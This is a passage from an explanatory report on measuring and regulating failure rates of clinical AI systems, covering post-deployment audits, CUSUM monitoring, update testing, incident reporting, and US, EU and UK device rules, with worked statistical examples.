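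Gommers and colleagues had planned for this by aiming to show only that AI-supported screening was not much worse, allowing at most 20% more interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval, an 18% increase, is just below that limit. The trial therefore supports using the AI to reduce radiologists' workload, but it does not establish that the AI prevents interval cancers.

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it is weaker evidence of benefit than it looks. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the number found at screening or later. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity with AI would still have been 78%, so most of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Many of those women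 probably benefited from an earlier diagnosis. Others may have had slow-growing cancers that would never have caused symptoms, and finding those raises sensitivity without preventing any harm.

Measuring the outcome directly also took years. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. Counting interval cancers required at least two more years of follow-up. Most hospitals can't run a trial like this, so they have to look for changes in more frequent events that they can observe sooner.

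### Audits after launch

After launch, a hospital can review outputs chosen at random or outputs followed by a warning sign. Warning signs include a doctor overriding the advice, a pharmacist's query, a drug stopped within days of starting, and an unplanned return to hospital. Reviewers find more failures per hour by following warning signs, but only a random sample lets them estimate how many failures produced no warning.

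Suppose a system produces 20,000 outputs in a month. Reviewers check all 200 that show a warning sign and find 30 failures. As in the earlier two-stage review, they also check a random sample of 300 of the other 19,800 and find 3 failures. This suggests about 198 failures among those 19,800 (95% interval 41 to 572). By that estimate, checking only the outputs with warning signs would have found about one failure in eight.

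Outcomes become harder to interpret once staff act on the system's alerts. Suppose a model raises alerts for 200 patients at risk of collapse, 100 of whom would collapse without treatment. If the alerts prompt treatment that prevents 40 of those collapses, the share of alerts that look correct falls from 50% to 30% because the system is helping. Alerts can also look more accurate than they are when they prompt the tests or treatment that define the condition, as may have happened with the sepsis model. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends comparing patients treated with and without the system, assigning them at random where possible. It also cautions that close agreement between clinicians and a model may mean only that the clinicians rely on it too much.

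### How quickly a chart detects a rise

If an evaluator audits some outputs every week, the number of failures will vary by chance. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart combines evidence from successive weeks, so several slightly bad weeks can raise an alarm even if none would alone.

Suppose clinicians audit 50 random outputs a week. The usual failure rate is 2%, or one failure a week, and the hospital wants to know soon if it rises to 6%, or three a week. The chart tracks a running total that starts at 0. Each week, the evaluator adds that week's failures to the total and subtracts 2, the midpoint between one and three. If the result is negative, the total goes back to 0. An alarm sounds when the total reaches 4.

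If the weekly failure counts were 1, 3, 2, 4 and 3, the chart's values would be 0, 1, 1, 3 and 4, so the alarm would sound in the fifth week. The table compares the chart's average time to an alarm, starting from 0, with that of a simpler rule that raises an alarm only when there are five or more failures in a single week.

| True failure rate | CUSUM chart | Five or more failures in one week |
|---|---|---|
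| 2% (false alarms) | about 620 weeks | about 310 weeks |
| 4% | 14 weeks | 20 weeks |
| 6% | 4.4 weeks | 5.6 weeks |

The CUSUM chart detects both increases sooner and raises half as many false alarms. Even so, if the system produces 1,000 outputs a week and its failure rate rises to 6%, it will fail about 260 times before the average alarm, compared with about 90 times over the same period at the old rate. Auditing more outputs or lowering the alarm threshold would shorten the delay, but a lower threshold would also raise more false alarms.

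The delay also depends on how soon reviewers can recognise a failure. They can see a wrong dose on the day of the audit, but a missed cancer may take two years to appear, and they can't count it on the chart until then.

A single chart can also miss a serious problem in a small group. If 1% of patients are on dialysis and their failure rate rises from 2% to 60%, the overall rate rises only from 2% to about 2.6%. The weekly audit would find 1.3 failures on average instead of 1, so the chart would take a very long time to signal the change. Hospitals should audit high-risk groups separately. For a group that small, reviewing every output may take less work than auditing random samples until they include enough of these patients.

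### Testing again after an update

A chart detects a bad update only after it has affected patients, so a hospital should test each new version before switching to it. The simplest test runs both versions on the same set of past cases, including every failure that clinicians have confirmed, and compares the results case by case. If each version fails on 20 of 1,000 cases but only eight of those cases are the same, the new version fails on 12 cases that the old one handled correctly, even though the total number of failures is unchanged. Running each of those 12 cases several more times would show which of the new failures are systematic.

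An evaluator should look at more than one kind of result, because an update can improve a system's performance on some cancers and not others. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a mammography system on Norwegian screening data. The older version gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer version gave it to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which screening had missed, the figures were 45.0% and 44.5%, so the update brought no gain.

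The Swedish trial used the older version, 1.7. Its result on interval cancers therefore applies strictly to that version, and measuring the outcome again for every new release would be impractical. A hospital can instead compare versions on stored mammograms, where it already knows which women later developed cancer.

Past cases may not reveal problems with a new data feed or record layout, so a short silent run alongside the old version is a sensible next step. Suppliers who run a model on their own servers may also change it without telling the hospital. Running a small fixed set of cases every day, several times each, would help detect such changes.

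### What incident reports can show

Staff who notice a failure may report it to the hospital, the manufacturer or an outside body. These reports can reveal kinds of failure that no evaluator thought to test. They can't give a failure rate, because the number of reports also depends on how much people use the system, how many failures they notice, and how often they report the ones they notice.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
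|---|---|---|
| Uses in a year | 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Failure rate | 0.1% | 1% |
| Failures | 400 | 200 |
| Share noticed and reported | 10% | 5% |
| Reports | 40 | 10 |

System 2 fails ten times as often but prompts a quarter as many reports. A change in the number of reports over time can be just as misleading. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a language-model assistant at a European university hospital. During a one-month pilot, 28 physicians had 482 conversations with it. After the hospital made it available to everyone, 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations in five months, about six times as many per month, but the amount of feedback fell. Yuksel concludes that people report less as a tool becomes routine and that hospitals also need automated monitoring.

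Reports are also biased towards failures that staff recognise, so errors that look plausible will be underrepresented. Some faults, like those of the original Epic sepsis model, are almost impossible for individual users to notice.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes reports about medical devices in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and clinicians and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA warns users not to calculate or compare rates from these reports, since many events go unreported, some appear more than once, and the database doesn't record how often people use each device. Software that the FDA does not regulate as a device may not appear there.

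In August 2026, ECRI (2026), an American patient-safety nonprofit, announced that it was extending its Problem Reporting Network to collect and investigate errors involving AI. Pennic (2026), in *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*, describes this as a response to a gap in clinical data. A shared network can connect errors that would look like isolated mistakes at each hospital. For example, if three hospitals each report one wrong dose for a painkiller patch, the errors may be part of a systematic failure.

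A hospital can then estimate how often the reported error occurs by searching its own stored outputs. Suppose 1,200 of its patients use such patches. If reviewers check a random 150 of them and find the same error in 9, the failure rate among these patients is about 6%, with a 95% interval of 3% to 11%.

ECRI also plans to work with the FDA on tracking how AI devices perform in hospitals, and is seeking American hospitals to help develop the method, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI's Marcus Schabacker urged buyers to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline. In the earlier example, 260 failures occurred before the alarm. If no one had the authority to take the device offline, about 60 more would occur each week while the hospital decided what to do.

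## What regulators and reporting standards require

Reporting to ECRI is voluntary, but the law requires manufacturers of medical devices to show that their products are safe. No regime in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom sets a general limit on how often a clinical AI may fail. Most leave the manufacturer to choose a limit and justify it. The table shows the requirements as of December 2026.

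| Regime | Evidence on rare or subgroup failures | Numerical limit | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device law | Safety and effectiveness, often by comparison with an older device | No general limit | Yes |
| US guidance on AI devices | Results for subgroups, plans for testing changes | None | No |
| EU device law | Repeatability, clinical evaluation, reports of rising incident rates | None | Yes |
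| EU AI Act | Accuracy for specific groups, tests against preset thresholds | Set by the manufacturer | Yes, but high-risk duties start in 2027 and 2028 |
| British device law | Safety and performance, incident reports | None | Yes |
| NHS clinical safety standards | A log of hazards and a written safety case | None, but a risk matrix | Yes, in England |
| ISO 14971 (risk management) | Severity and probability of each harm | Set by the manufacturer | Voluntary, but widely expected |

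### Devices and exempt software in the United States

Most AI devices reach the American market through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. FDA reviewers assess whether the new device is as safe and effective as the older one, and this comparison does not always require an estimate of how often the new device fails. Some types of device have their own performance requirements.

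FDA guidance describes the evidence reviewers expect, but a manufacturer may use another approach. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the agency as saying that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities".

The guidance most relevant to failure distributions is an FDA draft. It covers AI-enabled software from design to maintenance after sale (Morrison Foerster, 2025) and recommends reporting results separately for patient subgroups. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* adds that the FDA increasingly expects developers to test on representative populations and monitor for declining performance. In February 2026, the final version was still on the lower-priority part of the FDA's guidance agenda.

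*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the FDA's final guidance on updates to AI devices. A predetermined change control plan lists the changes a manufacturer intends to make to a device and how it will test each one. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The plan helps an evaluator because it sets the pass criteria before anyone has seen the new version's results. An unchanged overall pass rate would be a weak criterion, since an update can cause new failures while fixing old ones.

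The FDA has so far only asked for ideas on how to assess the performance of AI-enabled medical devices after sale. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes the agency's request for comments on metrics, data sources and the events that should trigger a new assessment. The request did not add to manufacturers' existing duty to report incidents.

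Some clinical language models fall outside these rules. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software that meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. The last criterion matters most for language models, because a model's fluent explanation may not reflect the actual basis for its output.

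The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation of the exemption and replaces a stricter version from 2022. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is "clinically appropriate". Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) note that the FDA did not define that phrase. The National Law Review reports that the agency also stopped treating time-critical decisions as a reason for software to fail the third criterion.

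A tool that suggests drug changes to a doctor from written records could therefore be exempt, while one that reads the patient's X-ray could not. The exemption covers only advice to professionals, so a system that advises patients directly does not qualify. The FDA does not review failure rates for exempt software, so a hospital's own test may be the only independent one.

### An insulin system with a language model

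In December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, a system that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company describes it as the first cleared software device with language models that talk to patients. A clinician sets the starting dose, maximum dose, glucose targets and rules for adjustment. The patient reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the software calculates an insulin instruction from the clinician's rules.

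The evidence is set out in the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the device. The FDA compared UpDoc with an older insulin system, d-Nav, which has the same intended use. Under both clinical studies and non-clinical performance, the entry is "Not applicable". The decision instead rested on two kinds of evidence:

- Usability studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks. The FDA concluded that they could do so safely, but the summary gives no number of participants or errors.
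- Software documents covering design, risk analysis, cybersecurity and testing across expected situations. The summary gives no number of tests.

The material the FDA has published includes no results for subgroups or repeated conversations, and no mention of a language model. The full submission may contain more, but a hospital cannot calculate a failure rate from the published material.

This may be less alarming than it looks. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, concludes from public records that the language model handles the conversation while fixed rules calculate the dose. Engineers can test such rules thoroughly without repeated runs.

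The conversation is harder to test than the fixed rules that calculate the dose. If a patient reports a glucose reading of 120 and the system records 210, the rules will correctly calculate a dose for the wrong number. The authorised change plan requires later versions to pass 100% of the automated software tests, with no incorrect unit conversions. The upper bound this puts on the error rate depends on the number of tests. If the conversation part misrecorded 1% of readings at random, it would still pass 100 independent tests about 37% of the time.

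### Tools that draft radiology reports

Tools that draft radiology reports produce much more open-ended output. *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) reported in June 2026 that two systems for drafting chest X-ray reports had received breakthrough designation. This status gives a manufacturer more contact with the FDA and faster review but does not authorise sale.

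A third company received the designation in November. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company's announcement, states that its product is for investigational use only. In a pilot study, showing radiologists a draft report reduced reporting time by 49% (95% interval 43% to 54%). In the company's own validation, the drafts contained an average of 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed, across 14 types of finding.

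These averages leave out most of what a hospital needs to know about failures. An average of 63% could mean 63% for every finding, or 95% for seven of them and 31% for the other seven. The announcement also gives no figure for false findings in the drafts, or for how often radiologists signed a report containing one.

Harrison.ai adds that it has processed more than 16 million studies with no serious incidents reported. Most of those studies must have involved its other products, and as explained earlier, the absence of reports cannot establish a failure rate.

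Direct evidence of benefit to patients is rare even for authorised devices. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) summarises an analysis of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the FDA. Only 34 (2.5%) were linked to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated three using outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. That count excludes unregistered studies. A device that measures an organ on a scan may not need a mortality trial, but the lack of outcome data is more serious for systems that recommend treatment.

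### The FDA's proposals for generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper that comes much closer to the methods needed to estimate failure distributions. On its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page, the FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set expectations for the evidence in future submissions. Comments closed on October 19.

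The FDA's discussion paper proposes to evaluate devices somewhat as medicine evaluates doctors, by testing their competence on a range of tasks and then observing them in more realistic settings. The amount of evidence required would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A device that advises on adjusting insulin would therefore need more evidence than one that recommends hydrocortisone for poison ivy. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the proposal in detail.

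The first stage would test the finished product, not just the language model inside it, on up to ten elements. One covers repeated runs, rewordings, reordered inputs and long conversations. Another covers performance in subgroups, including people with different dialects and levels of literacy. A third covers calculations, such as adjusting doses for weight or kidney function, where rubrics often miss errors. Both missed emergencies and unnecessary escalation would count as failures, so a system could not pass by sending everyone to hospital.

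In the second stage, manufacturers would confirm these results with one or more of five methods: tests on past patients' data, silent trials (which the FDA calls shadow deployment), encounters with actors playing patients, clinicians' review of real cases, and prospective studies. Graders, including any that are language models, would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model.

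Even this proposal contains no minimum number of runs, no list of required subgroups and no acceptable failure rate. In the paper, the FDA asks 26 questions by Lenz's count (2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*), including how manufacturers should set sample sizes for open-ended outputs. Patients, clinicians and companies sent hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

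### The European Union's two laws

In the EU, most clinical AI that influences diagnosis or treatment must meet the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Rule 11 of the regulation places software that informs such decisions in at least class IIa. The software is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Manufacturers in all three classes need approval from an independent organisation called a notified body.

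Annex I of the Regulation requires software to have "repeatability, reliability and performance" in line with its intended use. Manufacturers must also reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. The Regulation sets no numerical threshold for either requirement. A notified body could ask a manufacturer to run each case several times, but the Regulation does not require this or define how much a language model's answers may vary.

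Article 88 requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of certain incidents after sale, even when none of them is serious. Manufacturers must specify in advance how they will detect such an increase. A CUSUM chart could meet this requirement.

The AI Act of 2024 adds more specific duties for high-risk systems, which include medical devices that a notified body must assess. Article 9 requires manufacturers to test these systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand. The technical documentation must give accuracy both overall and for the specific groups on whom the system will be used. Where appropriate, the instructions for users must also describe performance on those groups. These are the clearest subgroup requirements in any of the regimes, though manufacturers still choose the thresholds and, to a large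 extent, the groups.

These duties are law but do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as emergency patient triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A separate December 2025 proposal to revise the device rules would make less of the Act apply directly to medical devices, so the 2028 duties may change again. Meanwhile, the Medical Device Regulation still applies in full.

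### Device law and NHS standards in the United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. In Great Britain, the binding rules are the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which have included stronger monitoring and incident reporting duties since June 2025 but do not set an AI failure rate. Much medical software is in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers certify their own products, although the MHRA has proposed moving more of it into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

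The MHRA is also working out what evidence to require for AI. Its AI Airlock, launched in 2024, lets selected manufacturers work with it on problems such as detecting errors in generated text, but taking part does not authorise a product. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to recommend a new framework.

The NHS in England has two clinical safety standards that are mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use it. Both can cover software that is not a medical device. The manufacturer and the organisation must each appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log, and write a safety case explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable.

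The accompanying guidance provides a matrix of five severity levels and five likelihood levels. The likelihood levels are labelled with words, such as "very low", so two hospitals could assign the same 0.1% failure rate to different levels. Severity depends partly on whether a hazard could harm one patient or several. A systematic failure can therefore deserve a higher severity rating than a sporadic one with the same overall rate, because it can harm many similar patients before anyone notices. A hospital that logged both as "incorrect AI output" could easily lose this distinction.

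### Applying ISO 14971 to a 0.1% bound

ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The standard is voluntary, but regulators in all three jurisdictions recognise it, and most manufacturers follow it. The manufacturer lists the hazards and the sequences of events through which each could cause harm, estimates the risk, and compares it with criteria set in advance. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer reduces it and checks the remaining risk.

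The companion guide ISO/TR 24971 gives example categories of probability. "Frequent" means at least 1 in 1,000. The next three, "probable", "occasional" and "remote", each cover a tenfold range, so "remote" runs from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a million. Anything rarer is "improbable". The standard does not require these categories. The manufacturer has to state whether the probability is per use, per patient or per year.

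Suppose a system that renews prescriptions could miss a dangerous drug interaction. If it misses none in a test of 2,995 random patients, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1%. This bound applies to the probability of a failure, not of harm. The following table covers three assumptions about what happens after a failure.

| Assumption | Upper bound on harm per renewal | Category |
|---|---|---|
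| Every failure causes harm | 1 in 1,000 | Border of frequent and probable |
| Clinicians miss half of the failures, and a quarter of those cause harm | 1 in 8,000 | Probable |
| In addition, a fixed interaction check blocks 95% of the remaining failures | 1 in 160,000 | Remote |

Even the upper bound in the last row would allow up to 62 patients a year to be harmed in a health system with ten million annual renewals. That bound assumes that the interaction check works equally well on the errors clinicians miss, which the manufacturer would need to test. If all the failures occurred in 1% of patients, the upper bound for those patients would be 1 in 1,600, which is two categories higher. The manufacturer should therefore estimate the risk separately for any group in which failures might be concentrated.

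When no one can estimate the probability of harm, for example because a language model might make a kind of error that nobody has seen, ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to list the possible consequences and use that list to evaluate and control the risk. Manufacturers usually assume the worst plausible probability or judge the risk by severity alone. The related standard IEC 62304 assumes that the failure will happen for the purpose of classifying the software's safety.

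Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer must consider controls in a fixed order:

1. Remove the hazard by design, for example by not letting the system renew drugs with dangerous interactions.
2. Add a protective measure, such as an independent interaction check or a pharmacist's approval.
3. Give users warnings and training.

A label that tells doctors to check every output belongs to the third and weakest category. It does nothing about plausible errors that doctors miss even when they read the output.

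The manufacturer must then collect information after sale and revise the estimates. For instance, if the system produces one serious failure in its first 500 renewals, the 0.1% bound needs urgent review. At a failure rate of 0.1%, there would be only a 39% chance of at least one failure in 500 renewals, and at a lower rate the chance would be smaller. One failure is weak evidence on its own, but its cause may show that the test left out a group of patients.

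### What researchers have to report

Reporting guidelines are checklists of the information readers need to judge a published study. They don't determine whether a product can be sold, and they bind researchers only if a journal or funder requires them. Four of them cover different stages of clinical AI research.

| Guideline | Type of study | Repeated runs | Subgroup results | Error analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
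| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Development or evaluation of language models | Generation settings and consistency of outputs | Fairness, when interpreting the results | Mainly through metrics and human evaluation |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Diagnostic accuracy | No specific requirement | Variation in accuracy, and any fairness assessment | Any analysis of errors |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early use with real patients | No specific requirement | Planned subgroup analyses | Rate, causes, possible corrections and effects on care |
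| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials | No specific requirement, but the version must be stated | Under the general rules for trials | Results and method, or an explanation if there was no analysis |

TRIPOD-LLM comes closest to requiring repeated runs, because researchers should report how consistent the outputs were, along with settings such as temperature and random seed. It does not specify a number of runs, so a researcher could run each case once, state this clearly and still follow the guideline.

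DECIDE-AI has the most useful requirements on errors. Researchers who follow it have to define significant errors, explain how they looked for them, and report how often each occurred and whether anyone could correct it. CONSORT-AI is less detailed, but researchers must either report an error analysis or explain why they didn't do one.

None of the four requires an estimate of p(x), an upper bound on rare failures or a minimum number of patients per subgroup. To let other hospitals reuse the results, an evaluator should also publish the number of cases and failures in each stratum, the number of runs per case, and the number of cases that failed on none, some or all of the runs.

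### The case for requiring failure distributions

A regulator that looks only at the average failure rate can approve a system that fails on every patient in one group. Suppose the overall failure rate has to be below 1%, and a system fails on every dialysis patient but on nobody else. If 0.5% of patients are on dialysis, a test of 2,000 random patients would produce about ten failures. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate would then be 0.85%, so the system would pass, and testing more random patients would make it more likely to pass.

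In *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper for an American surgical society, Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) also warn that a system can have high overall accuracy and still fail in specific important cases. They call on hospitals to examine the type of errors a system makes as well as the rate. Hospitals can do this much more easily if manufacturers have to supply the data.

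### Cost and delay

The main objection is cost. At the $25 per case assumed earlier, showing that the overall failure rate is below 0.1% costs about $75,000. Showing the same for each of ten groups would cost about $750,000, not counting the cost of finding patients in rare groups. A large company could probably afford this, but a small developer or a hospital that built its own tool might not. Any list of groups can also be divided further, so the requirement has no natural end.

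A regulator could ask for less precision within groups. Showing that one group's failure rate is below 1% takes 299 cases without a failure, so ten groups need 2,990 cases, about as many as the single overall test. Having 95% confidence in all ten bounds at once takes 528 cases per group, at a total cost of about $132,000. A 1% bound is too weak for a fatal error, but testing to that bound would expose a system that fails on every dialysis patient. Repeated runs cost $5 each in this example, so running a few hundred cases three times would add a few thousand dollars.

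A separate objection is delay, which can harm patients when current care is worse than the new system. A 2025 petition described in AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* cites an "innovation gap" between the United States and Europe in radiology AI. More findings available to radiologists abroad do not by themselves prove that patients there do better.

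Suppose clinicians working alone make an error on 3% of patients. Suppose also that an AI system fails on 20% of dialysis patients, who make up 2% of the total, and on 0.6% of other patients.

| | Failures per 10,000 patients | Of which, among the 200 on dialysis |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 300 | 6 |
| AI for everyone | 99 | 40 |
| AI for everyone except dialysis patients | 65 | 6 |

If the system could help 10,000 patients a month, each month of delay would lead to about 201 additional failures. Excluding dialysis patients prevents about 34 failures a month, compared with using the AI for everyone. If finding the weak group delayed the whole launch by a month, it would take about six months of use to offset the additional failures, so on these numbers the objection to delay is strong.

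The regulator could authorise the system for groups with enough evidence and exclude the others until the manufacturer has tested them, instead of delaying the whole launch. That would give most patients the benefit immediately without exposing dialysis patients to a failure rate almost seven times as high as before.

Exclusion also has drawbacks. If the system works well on dialysis patients, they would miss out on better care while waiting for the test, and manufacturers might never pay to test a small group. A regulator could limit this delay by setting a deadline for the missing evidence. The software or the staff also need to recognise excluded patients reliably.

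### Clinicians and the same test

Critics can also object that doctors don't have to publish how often, and on which patients, they fail. Medical schools and licensing boards test doctors on a sample of knowledge and skills, then let them treat patients whose exact problems never appeared in an exam. The FDA's competency-based proposal, as Innolitics describes it, rests on similar reasoning. Requiring much more of AI could leave patients with clinicians who make more errors than the AI would but have never had to measure them.

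There are good reasons to treat doctors and AI systems somewhat differently. A doctor's recurring error affects that doctor's patients, while a systematic failure in one version of a model can affect the same kind of patient at hundreds of hospitals. Doctors share some mistakes because they often have similar training, but they also disagree and consult one another. Software is also easier to test repeatedly, because an evaluator can run the same case fifty times in new sessions, whereas a doctor would remember it.

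Comparison with current care is still essential, because a failure rate of 2% may be excellent for one task and terrible for another. A fair comparison would give clinicians and the system the same cases and information, and have graders judge both without knowing which was which. It would also compare them within each group, as in the table above, where the AI does three times better on average but dialysis patients would be much safer with their doctors.

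The FDA's paper suggests either the consensus of a qualified panel or a median clinician as the standard for open-ended outputs. The two standards could lead to different decisions about the same product, because a panel can correct its members' individual mistakes, while a median clinician works alone. Neither may describe current care well if the hospital's real alternative is a tired junior doctor at night.

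### Evidence before or after release

Some of the testing could move from before release to afterwards. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring. The consultancy Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before launch tests one version on one population, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells this kind of work, and the change would help its clients reach the market sooner, but its argument has some merit because live use eventually includes far more patients from rare groups than any affordable test.

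However, monitoring finds those failures only after they have reached patients. In the earlier example, about 260 failures occurred, on average, before the CUSUM chart raised an alarm. Testing before release is worth the extra time for severe errors in groups that clinicians can name in advance. Monitoring is a better substitute for that testing when errors are mild, quickly visible and easy to reverse.

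The exchange also depends on someone being required to do the monitoring, and the parties disagree about who that should be. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the trade group AdvaMed considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted new pathways. MedTech Dive found that, in the comments on real-world performance, patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it, and device companies opposed new universal requirements. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups made a similar case to the FDA about generative AI, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools.

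Developers know more about the model, but hospitals hold the patient records and see what happens after an error. A workable rule would probably make the manufacturer responsible for the monitoring plan and its cost, and require hospitals to supply a random sample of outputs with enough patients from each high-risk group. If the FDA relaxed its pre-release testing requirements without making such monitoring a condition of sale, nobody would have a clear duty to look for the failures the smaller test missed.
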